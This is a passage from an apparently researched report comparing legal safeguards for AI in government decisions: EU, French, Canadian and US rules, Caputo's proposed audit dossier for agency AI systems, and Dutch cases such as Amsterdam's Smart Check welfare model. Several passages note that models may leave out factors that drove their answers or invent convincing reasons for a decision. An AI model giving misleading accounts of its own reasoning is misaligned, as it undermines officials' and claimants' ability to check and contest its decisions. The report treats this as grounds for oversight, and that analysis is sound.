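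This right would be easy to avoid if an official's signature were enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, which is the loophole Green describes. The CJEU narrowed that loophole in an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023). Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. By the same logic, an agency whose staff nearly always follow an outside supplier's score could not easily claim that people make the decisions. It is less clear whether this applies to a score the agency calculates itself.

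The two rights therefore cover somewhat different cases. If an official has really weighed the case, the GDPR right may not apply, and the claimant would need Article 86 to learn what the system contributed. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, nevertheless expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because it considers the GDPR right equivalent and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

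Anyone who believes an agency has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documents that providers and deployers must keep under the Act. Since the amendment, these bodies have had to request the documents through the supervisory authority, which must respond without undue delay, though they keep any power they already had to ask an agency directly. EDRi counts this requirement among the changes that weaken or complicate the Act's safeguards.

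### France's standard for decisions without an official

The GDPR lets member states authorise fully automated decisions by law if they add safeguards. France did so for administrative decisions in 2018, and a group of senators challenged the law. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld it in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), which sets several conditions for using an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.

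The agency must state in the decision that it rests on an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request. If a protected secret prevents the agency from disclosing how the algorithm works, the agency may not decide by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The person can appeal to the agency, which must then reconsider the decision without relying exclusively on the algorithm. After that, the person can go to court.

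The most demanding condition is that the agency must master the processing and any changes to it, and be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied in their case. The court concluded that agencies may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

In practice, this nearly requires the agency to be able to reproduce the result. A formula for a housing allowance easily meets this standard, because an official can recalculate the amount and point to the figure that reduced it. A system that kept learning from new cases and adjusted itself without supervision would not meet it.

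The court did not consider language models in 2018, and they are a harder case. A model in use does not normally rewrite its own rules, so the ban on self-revision may not exclude it. The duty to explain probably excludes it, because a model's stated reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer. An agency would also lose its mastery of the system if the supplier replaced the model without telling it.

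French law also requires public bodies with at least 50 staff to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. A claimant can therefore see the rule in advance, have it explained after a refusal, and then put the case to an official. France's standard is the strictest of the four and is in force.

The duty of mastery has two weaknesses. First, an agency can often avoid it by having an official take part in the decision, so agencies whose systems nobody can explain have a reason to add nominal review. The CJEU's approach in SCHUFA could limit this tactic. Second, a rule everyone can understand may still be a bad one, as in the Arkansas home-care case.

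### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of federal ministers, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and has revised it several times, most recently in 2025. The directive applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so an agency cannot avoid it simply by involving a person.

Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At Level I, the effects of decisions are minor, brief and reversible. At Level IV, they are very serious and irreversible. The amount of human involvement depends on the level:

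- At Levels I and II, the system may decide without an official's direct involvement.
- At Levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

The directive thus treats human review of every output as not worth the effort when little is at stake. Even at the lower levels, the department has to test the system for bias, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision. When a higher-level system issues a refusal, the department must give the explanation with the decision.

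Before launching a system at Level II or above, the department must have outside experts review it, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The reviewers may come from a university, another government body or a specialist firm, for example. Unlike a caseworker, they can look for patterns across thousands of cases. The department must also publish its impact assessment. A Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval.

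The result depends heavily on the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself. Good answers about safeguards can lower the score, so a system near the boundary may drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. That is sensible if the safeguards work. If they exist mainly on paper, the department has given up the human decision and put little in its place, though outsiders can at least read the published answers and object.

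The directive also does little to regulate the quality of the final human decision. It requires training that enables staff to review and explain what the system does, but it sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that staff must catch. A caseworker who approves every Level III recommendation in 30 seconds would still count as making the final decision under the directive.

### The American minimum practices

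In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025, as the humanities grants were being cancelled. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. In April 2026, the federal inventory of AI uses still relied on M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

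- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment, which someone not involved in developing the system reviews
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it to interpret and act on its output
- provide suitable human oversight, with a failsafe where practicable
- offer the people affected a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- consult users and the public, where appropriate

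On paper, the memorandum contains much of what the critics want, and it is the only one of the four regimes that lists public feedback among its basic safeguards for each system. Human oversight is one of the seven safeguards, but its wording is vague. Officials do not have to approve each decision or verify the output, and phrases such as "where appropriate" let the agency decide how much oversight to provide.

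Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede the agency's critical work. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB.

Most high-impact entries in the inventory leave the safeguard fields blank, so the public record gives little reason for confidence that agencies comply. Agencies may have done more than they reported, but they do not have to publish the impact assessments that would show it. Canada's directive also covers systems that merely inform an official's decision, which avoids the American loophole for such systems.

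The memorandum binds agencies through OMB but does not itself give anyone a right to sue. A person harmed by an agency that skipped its tests would need another legal ground, such as the duty of reasoned decision-making or the constitutional claims that succeeded in the humanities case. A later administration can replace the memorandum without asking Congress, as the current administration did with the previous one.

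### How the laws bear on the argument

| | What an official must do | Records | Publication | Complaints | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Be able to interpret, override and stop the system | Logs for at least six months, rights assessment | Register entry with a summary of the assessment | National supervisory authority | Mostly from December 2027, with older government systems due by August 2030 |
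| France, decisions by algorithm alone | Reconsider the case on appeal | Enough to explain each decision in detail | Rules of the main algorithms | The agency, then a court | Yes |
| Canada | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Impact assessment, monitoring results | Assessment, plus expert review from Level II | Existing appeal routes | Yes |
| United States, high-impact AI | Provide suitable oversight | Tests, impact assessment, monitoring | Yearly inventory | Human review and appeal where appropriate | Yes |

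The critics' first point, that reviewers cannot reproduce a system's reasoning, has legal force mainly in France, where it limits which systems may decide alone. Under EU, Canadian and US law, an agency can use a system whose reasoning nobody can retrace if it meets the other legal duties. Applying the French standard to every government system would probably rule out language models, even where officials could easily verify the result.

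The AI Act, the Canadian directive and the American memorandum all combine human review with assessments and monitoring, so the critics are also only partly right that the law relies on human review, though many of the policies Green collected do. The main weakness of the three is that none requires an agency to measure how many wrong outputs its officials catch. Canada depends most on officials catching errors, because it requires a human to make the final decision when the stakes are highest.

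In the humanities grants case, the safeguards would have depended on the details of each law. France's rule comes closest to requiring ChatGPT's answers in the cancellation letters, because the letter must disclose the algorithm when no official takes part in the decision. A Canadian department would have had to publish an assessment before using ChatGPT this way. The use might not have counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, since Annex III covers essential public benefits and does not mention cultural grants.

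## A proposal to review the system's file instead of its reasoning

US agencies must test their high-impact AI systems and assess the likely harms, but nobody can sue an agency merely for failing to do so. In the working paper *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that courts include evidence of this work in their review. Judges would check whether the agency had tested, monitored and documented the system, and whether independent auditors had confirmed this, rather than try to work out how the system reached a decision. These checks could show whether a system works well overall, but they would reveal much less about whether it got a particular person's case wrong. Agencies may also struggle to get some of the evidence from the companies that sell them AI.

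### Why Caputo distrusts explanations

Courts have rarely been able to judge an agency's science or economics. Caputo argues that since the railway commissions of the late nineteenth century, courts have increasingly checked procedure instead, such as whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. He thinks these requirements have accumulated so much that agencies put their effort into paperwork that will survive a lawsuit rather than into making better decisions.

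With AI, checking the stated reasons reveals even less. Caputo says that if the reasons for a model's decision exist anywhere, they lie in patterns of activity inside the model that people cannot currently read. A court could still demand an explanation in ordinary language, but this would invite the agency to make one up afterwards. The court would then have verified "only that the agency can tell a good story about the system's outputs". The experiments in which models left out factors that had changed their answers support his argument.

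Caputo has similar doubts about officials, because psychologists have found that people often cannot say what influenced their own judgements. But an agency can run a model on thousands of cases, change one fact in each and run it again, which it could hardly do with a claims examiner. Caputo's plan relies on evidence from tests. A judge cannot tell whether a computer model of air pollution uses the right parameters, but can find out whether the agency validated it and kept monitoring its performance.

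### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo calls the file a Model and System Dossier. An agency would have to compile one whenever it adopted a new AI system that it would rely on to make rules or decide cases. The file has nine main parts.

| Part | What the agency records |
|---|---|
| Role | What the system does, whether officials review all, some or none of its outputs, and whether they use their discretion in practice |
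| Data | Where the training data came from, what data the system uses now, and any known gaps |
| Performance | Error rates and other measures, broken down by group and type of case |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, the weaknesses they exposed, and what the agency did about them |
| Monitoring | How staff will notice a decline in performance, and what result triggers a review |
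| Traceability | What staff can reconstruct about a single decision, and the limits of that evidence |
| Change log | Each change to the model or its data, and the reason for it |
| Responsible officials | Who owns the system, who can authorise changes, and who handles problems |
| Vendor limits | The agency's rights to audit the system, obtain data and switch supplier, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

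The file would be long for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits and short or unnecessary for one that sorts incoming mail.

Federal agencies must already document much of this for high-impact AI. The main difference is that the Dossier would be part of the administrative record, so someone challenging a decision could argue in court that the tests were inadequate or that the agency had ignored a known weakness.

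The entry on the system's role also covers whether officials ever overrule the system in practice, a question most oversight laws neglect. This information would reveal an office where nobody does, but it would not show whether officials overrule the right outputs.

### An update to a benefits model

A Dossier goes out of date when the model changes. Caputo thinks that full public procedure for every small adjustment would freeze the use of AI, but that an agency should not be able to change who gets benefits without telling anyone. He would require it to act when a change is "material", judged by four kinds of effect:

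- **Outcomes:** the system approves a substantially different share of cases, or the results shift between groups.
- **Reasoning:** different factors drive the results, such as medical evidence instead of work history.
- **Populations:** the system gets worse for one group, even if it improves on average.
- **Architecture:** the developer replaces the model's basic structure instead of retraining it.

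In a hypothetical example, an agency uses a model to decide disability claims and has set in advance a threshold of 3 percentage points for changes in the approval rate. The supplier updates the model, and approvals fall from 62% to 57%. This 5-point fall exceeds the threshold, so the agency must presume that the change is material.

The agency first needs to know whether the update caused the fall, which it can test by running both versions on the same past claims. Comparing 400 claims from before the update with 400 from after it would not settle the question, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of more than 5 points, and the applicants may also have changed. Suppose the agency runs both versions on 2,000 past claims, and the old version approves 1,240 while the new one approves 1,140. The difference of 100 is the net result of 160 new refusals and 60 new approvals. Officials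 then decide those 220 claims themselves, without seeing what either version decided.

| | New version refuses, old version approved | New version approves, old version refused |
|---|---|---|
| New version is right | 120 | 50 |
| Old version was right | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 60 |

Across 2,000 applicants, the new version corrects 170 errors and introduces 50, so the model's accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. But 40 of the new errors are refusals of eligible people whom the old version would have approved. Suppose 30 of those people were among the 200 who applied in Spanish. The update would then newly refuse, wrongly, 15% of Spanish-language applicants and about 0.6% of everyone else. The agency would discover this only if it broke the results down by language.

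Under Caputo's plan, the agency would have to update the Dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effect. In this case it would:

- record the new version, the reason for the update, the test results for each group and the official who authorised it
- give notice that the model has changed
- explain that it expects about 50 fewer approvals per 1,000 claims, and why

An agency would not normally have to invite public comments when it updates its system. However, Caputo argues that an update that materially alters the standard the system applies amends the agency's rule, so the agency must follow the usual procedure for amending rules. A new version that only reads medical records more accurately keeps the same standard. But if it refuses everyone with less than six months of records, and the regulation sets no such minimum, the agency has made a new rule without giving the public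 a chance to comment.

A threshold for outcomes can miss important changes. Two updates that each cut the approval rate by 2 points would not reach the 3-point threshold unless the agency measured from the last version it had announced. An update that wrongly refused 100 more people and wrongly approved 100 others would leave the approval rate unchanged. Caputo's other criteria might catch such an update, but only if the agency tested for them.

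His suggestion for detecting changed reasoning looks weaker. He would compare the model's internal activity on a fixed set of cases before and after retraining. Almost any retraining alters that activity, so a difference would not show that medical evidence had displaced work history. It would be more informative to change one fact in each test case and compare the model's decisions before and after retraining, and nobody would have to interpret its internal activity.

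### What a refused applicant can learn

Suppose the new version refuses a claim that a woman made in Spanish, and she obtains the system's file. She can learn when the model changed, how far approvals fell, how often the new version is wrong on Spanish-language claims, and who authorised the update. If the agency never tested it on those claims, she can use that as an argument in court.

A claimant cannot learn from the file whether the model wrongly refused her, because an overall error rate doesn't show whether a particular decision was wrong. If the agency or its supplier has kept the old version of the model in working order, the agency could rerun her claim on it. A different result would be a good reason for an official to look again, though it would not prove that the refusal was wrong.

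Publishing documents about a system doesn't guarantee that applicants will understand it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a Canadian system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. It compares the government's impact assessment and an expert review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, but applicants tried to work out the decision criteria by comparing experiences with one another. The study also found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting and uncertainty. Reddit users may be more frustrated than most applicants. Caputo's file could also be more informative than Canada's questionnaire, which consists largely of fixed-choice questions, but it would still be a technical document written mainly for courts and auditors.

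Caputo wants applicants to receive individual explanations as well, and expects AI to make these much cheaper to write. A letter might tell the woman that her medical evidence does not rule out sedentary work and explain what evidence she would need to win an appeal. That would be far more useful than a standard refusal letter. Because the model could invent a convincing reason, he would have agencies check each citation against the case file and test whether the stated factor changes decisions in similar cases. He accepts that these checks would not guarantee accuracy.

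### Deference to audit

Under the plan, a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had compiled the Dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the audit standard. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Courts would be more sceptical of an agency that had not done these things.

A challenger could overcome the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. In the benefits example, a lawyer for Spanish-speaking applicants could point to the 30 wrongful refusals. The court could order the agency to correct that problem without stopping the whole system. Caputo is wary of cancelling every decision a flawed system has made, because this could leave large numbers of people waiting for new decisions,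 including many the flaw never affected.

The presumption could weaken a protection that already exists. Ascher and Lewis point out that an agency relying on a mathematical model must give a "full analytical defense" of any aspect that someone challenges. Under Caputo's plan, an agency that passed its audit could wait for the challenger to find a flaw. That is reasonable if the file contains thorough tests, because few claimants could afford to run their own. But if the file has every required document and the tests are weak, the agency gains an advantage in court and the claimant gets little in return.

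Caputo's plan would make courts examine agencies' use of AI more closely than they probably do now. Jones and Ünel expect judges to ignore how an agency used AI if the final rule appears sound. They want agencies to disclose the model, its supplier and the assessment of its risks, and to let the public comment on these choices. Caputo would only require agencies to give notice of most material changes, so outsiders might not get to object until they sued.

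### Whether audits would become paperwork

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to Caputo, but he raises the most obvious objection himself, which is that his proposal adds procedure to a government he says is already overloaded with it. A court that cannot judge a model can only check whether the agency followed the audit rules, and an agency could learn to satisfy those rules without improving the model. Many safeguard fields in the federal AI inventory are blank, which gives some reason to doubt that agencies would take the audits seriously.

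His main reply is that with AI, the cost of overseeing government might grow more slowly than the complexity of its work, because agencies could automate audits and reuse them across systems. In the past, he argues, the cost grew at least as fast as the complexity. He accepts that if this does not change, the Dossier will be another layer of procedure and his proposal will have failed.

Whether an audit takes less time than checking every claim could depend on how often the model changes. Suppose an audit takes 2,000 hours and the system decides 20,000 claims a year. That is 6 minutes per claim, compared with 40 minutes for a proper check of each one in the earlier invented example. If the supplier replaces the model four times a year and each version needs a full audit, the figure rises to 24 minutes. Caputo also assumes that verifying work generally takes less work than producing it, which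 was probably untrue of the asylum summaries. Agencies could test this assumption by recording how long the first few Dossiers and their updates take, before Congress or the courts extend the plan to every system.

Caputo also hopes auditing will eventually cover the substance of decisions. AI systems could check every case instead of a sample, and researchers might learn to read a model's internal reasoning well enough to see whether it considered a particular objection. He describes this as speculative, and the Dossier does not depend on it.

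The plan needs auditors who are willing to report bad news. Caputo regards audit units inside agencies as necessary but insufficient, because they may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots. He would add:

- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress
- agencies' inspectors general, who investigate failures
- a central office, perhaps within OMB, to review the systems with the greatest impact

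The Government Accountability Office is the most clearly independent of the agencies because it answers to Congress. An office within OMB would answer to the same White House that is pressing agencies to adopt AI. Caputo acknowledges that the outside auditors would need more technical capacity. Without it, they would have to rely on tests that the agency or its supplier chose and ran.

### What suppliers need not hand over

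An agency cannot put information in the file if its supplier refuses to provide it. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that standard purchasing rules often let suppliers refuse. Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the route for commercial products, which they must use wherever a suitable product exists. Under Part 12, an agency may ask for training data or audit logs, but the supplier does not have to give it more than other customers get.

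Goodwin and Salem recommend using Part 15 of the FAR instead when AI will support decisions that courts review. Under Part 15, an agency can negotiate its own terms, including access for auditors. They accept that this takes longer and would not use it for routine purchases.

They go too far in claiming that agencies generally cannot buy a model under Part 12 and also meet the legal standard for rulemaking. They argue that an agency needs to know how a model was trained to judge whether it absorbed improper factors, such as racial stereotypes. But finding stereotypes in the training data would not show whether they affect a particular kind of decision. Paired tests like those in the loan experiment would provide better evidence, and an agency can run them and measure error rates with ordinary access to the model.

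Unannounced updates are harder to deal with. In the benefits example, if the supplier had said nothing, the agency would have had to notice the fall in approvals after the new version had already refused people. The right to advance notice of changes, and to keep the old version for comparison, could therefore be more useful to an agency than the training data.

The White House has tried to improve the information agencies request from AI suppliers. A 2024 memorandum told agencies to negotiate for enough information to manage risks and carry out impact assessments, MeriTalk reported. The Trump administration replaced it with a memorandum whose topics include privacy, the use of government data and American-made AI. In December 2025, OMB told agencies buying language models to seek enough documentation to assess how a supplier manages risk, but not to demand sensitive technical data such as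 model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves (Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025)).

None of these memoranda binds suppliers directly. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* concludes that binding them would require changes to the FAR or to agencies' own purchasing rules. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that could bind them. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, call it the first acquisition clause specifically about AI. Technology companies objected that it threatened their intellectual property, and Goodwin and Salem doubt that such a clause can work while the purchase follows commercial terms. The terms may still change, because the government is rewriting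 the FAR and formal rulemaking is under way in 2026, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026).

Caputo proposes that agencies insist on audit rights, access to data and the ability to switch suppliers. If a supplier withheld something, the agency would have to record what was missing and why, and a court could decide whether the secrecy was justified. The court could also let the challenger's experts see trade secrets in confidence. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide matters that affect people's rights. For the most important functions, the government might have to build its own systems. These proposals are sensible, but an agency has to secure the contract terms before it depends on the supplier.

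A technical method could settle part of the dispute over secrecy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes remote attestation, in which a computer produces cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. An agency could use this to confirm that its supplier had not secretly replaced the model, without seeing how the model works. According to the paper, the method cannot show that a system treats groups fairly or that officials oversee it well.

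### The work left for human reviewers

Caputo's plan lets an agency have officials check every output, only flagged ones or none, as long as it records which. For routine claims, he suggests that AI could help officials by finding evidence they have missed and flagging cases for closer review. He also sees an advantage in having one or a few systems decide most claims, because correcting a system corrects every later case, while an examiner whose bias is exposed on appeal may go on making the same mistake. But an undetected error is also more dangerous, because the system repeats it in every similar case.

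Caputo would have people make choices about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept in exchange for lower emissions. In an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), he warned that delegating governance to AI may undermine its legitimacy. An agency could still hide such a choice inside a benefits model by tuning it to avoid wrongful payments even if that means more wrongful refusals. Caputo would therefore have the agency state in the record how it chose the balance between the two errors.

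Where officials do review outputs, Caputo, like IMDA, wants agencies to audit those officials' approvals. For the highest-stakes decisions, he would require officials to write their own reasons instead of clicking to accept. The housing department did nearly the reverse with SweetREX, the tool for cutting regulations. According to Goodwin and Salem, the department presumed the tool's recommendations were correct and made staff justify any disagreement in writing, so agreeing was easiest.

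An audit also needs people who can decide cases without the system. In the benefits example, officials had to work through 220 claims by hand to find that 40 of the new refusals were wrong. At an hour each, that takes 220 hours, whereas checking all 20,000 of a year's claims at 40 minutes each would take more than 13,000. Caputo's plan could therefore replace much routine review with a small amount of careful work. But the officials would correct only the claims in their sample. Anyone else the model wrongly refused would have to appeal, and would need an official with the time and authority to reconsider the claim.

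## Registers and public participation in Dutch cities

Caputo's file of tests is only a proposal, but Dutch cities have tried two other safeguards that critics recommend. They keep algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms a government uses, and some ask residents about a system before using it. In one city, neither the register nor the impact assessment behind it recorded how often a benefits system made mistakes, so outsiders had little evidence to support a complaint. In Amsterdam, benefit recipients asked the city to abandon a model that picked welfare applications to investigate. The city changed the model and went ahead, stopping only when its own tests went badly.

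### A benefits system and its register entry

The Dutch interior ministry runs a national register of algorithms to help citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors keep a check on government. Some cities have their own. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies one entry in the register of an unnamed city. That register lists 18 algorithms in use and two that the city has retired.

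The entry describes Avola, which caseworkers use when deciding whether someone qualifies for welfare. Avola is a rule engine, software that applies legal rules written as a series of conditions. An official with the same facts could in principle work through the rules and reach the same result, so the critics' complaint about reasoning that nobody can reproduce hardly applies. For the same reason, Avola should be easier to document than a language model.

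Of the study's eight participants, four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil-society groups. The researchers interviewed the city staff and drew a map of the people, data and procedures around Avola, mostly from the register entry. In three-hour workshops, two of the city staff and all four outsiders marked what was missing from it, first alone and then together. The researchers combined the six maps and worked out how an eligible person might lose benefits, using a method engineers developed to prevent industrial accidents.

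The entry names Avola's datasets, the laws it applies and the ways to complain. It also reports that the city carried out impact assessments on data protection and fundamental rights, but gives only a "Yes" for each. The outsiders wanted to know who had taken part in the assessments, what they had found, and whether they still applied to the current version. The outsiders also couldn't tell how the city handled complaints. One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

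The register entry for Avola stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. A civil-society participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality staff check.

### Errors too marginal to count

The city gave the researchers the rights assessment itself. They found no evidence in it that Avola violated anyone's rights, and little evidence of how well Avola worked. The city had answered a question about error measures by saying that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". The assessment also mentioned "legal tests" before deployment without describing them. De Troya and colleagues suspect that the city lacked the expertise or resources to do better, and note that the company that built Avola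 may have tested it more thoroughly than the assessment shows.

Even a very low error rate can matter. A system that handled 10,000 cases a year and got 0.5% wrong (invented figures) would make 50 errors, some of which might cost a household its income. The city could estimate the error rate by having officials decide a random sample of cases without Avola.

Without such figures, it is hard to build a case against the system from one person's complaint. One of the ombudsman's staff worried that Avola might use outdated records. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives a similar example, in which an algorithm refuses someone benefits because it uses old figures from when they had too much money to qualify. At the city in the study, a complaint about such a refusal would go to the caseworker responsible, who could correct it. But the city did not track error measures, so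 it might never notice if 40 other people had the same problem.

An ombudsman or civil-society group could look for the pattern and, if necessary, go to court, but they would need evidence such as error rates or test results. They could request the assessment under the freedom-of-information law, but they would find only the remark about marginal errors. In the humanities grants case, the government had the decisive records and failed to hand them over. Here the city may never have measured the errors, in which case a right to see documents would not help.

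The study shows how Avola could harm people but does not establish that it has. It covers one system in one city, and no caseworkers, benefit recipients or developers took part. De Troya and colleagues also see value in registers, citing research that found keeping one pushes organisations to list their systems and consider the risks. They recommend involving readers with more expertise, such as ombudsmen, journalists and civil-society groups, in designing registers. This makes sense because an ombudsman with a dozen similar complaints is much more likely than most claimants to study a table of error rates.

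### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review and two partners, follows a model called Smart Check from its design in 2019 to its end in 2023. When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

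Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more applications with serious errors. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The city also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace.

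The process also included several stages of human review. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one official would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide the claim. But if the first official accepted a wrong flag, the applicant would face an investigation, and granting the benefit afterwards could not undo that harm.

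### The objections of benefit recipients

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says the council wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council was still opposed after two more meetings, but its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop some that might introduce bias, including age.

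In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, given the strong emotions around the benefits system.

Some people may object to government AI whatever safeguards it has. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

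The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and did not get to vote on it.

### What the tests found

The city first tested the model for bias in May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's letter. Lighthouse Reports, one of the partners in the investigation, describes the test in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications, and investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

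Whether the model was biased, and against whom, depended on how bias was measured. The table compares the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
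| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. On the fourth, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag against them was more likely to be wrong. The city used the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making one measure equal will make another unequal. Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters most, even though a test can calculate all four.

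By the city's measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers' past decisions and found roughly the opposite bias, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap between the two groups, but it didn't help men, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration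 background.

In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the model's threshold too low. This probably explains the excess flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women where the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men (15%), a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 146 wrong flags, a gap that chance alone could produce.

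The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the human screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no caseworker results from the same months to compare with the model's.

De Koning and others wanted to keep testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

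### What participation added to the tests

The Participation Council improved the list of characteristics and questioned whether the city should score applicants at all. Van der Vliet says the risk of discrimination was one reason the group opposed the pilot, so the results did not surprise her. But nobody could have learned from three meetings that the first version would wrongly flag more men and the second more women, because that required data on who had been wrongly flagged.

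The tests could not resolve the objection that the whole project was disproportionate. Even a model with equal error rates for every group would have scored every applicant to find a small number of fraudulent claims.

The city ended Smart Check because of the test results and the political difficulty of defending them, 20 months after the Participation Council had asked it to stop. If the Participation Council had been able to block the project, the city would have saved much of the money. It could still have tested its caseworkers for bias, which does not require a model. But a veto would also have stopped a model that turned out to be fairer than the caseworkers.

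Amsterdam's public record of Smart Check is poor. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still lists fairer treatment and better selection among the system's advantages, and does not mention the pilot's results or why the city stopped it. The city's guide to public participation, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" and notes that the city discontinued the algorithm, but omits that the Participation Council had asked the city to do so.

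Journalists found this out because the city gave them the code, several versions of the model and error counts for different groups. To protect applicants' data, the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not reproduce all of its earlier results. Even so, the journalists had the kind of evidence that the outsiders in the Avola study lacked.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that records like Amsterdam's guide are subject to what they call the legibility trap. An agency has to document participation to get credit for it, so it decides in advance what to record, such as attendance or comments on data security. The record then omits demands that don't fit, above all the demand not to use a system. Pandey and Saxena think better-run meetings cannot solve this, because the agency has fixed the categories before anyone speaks.

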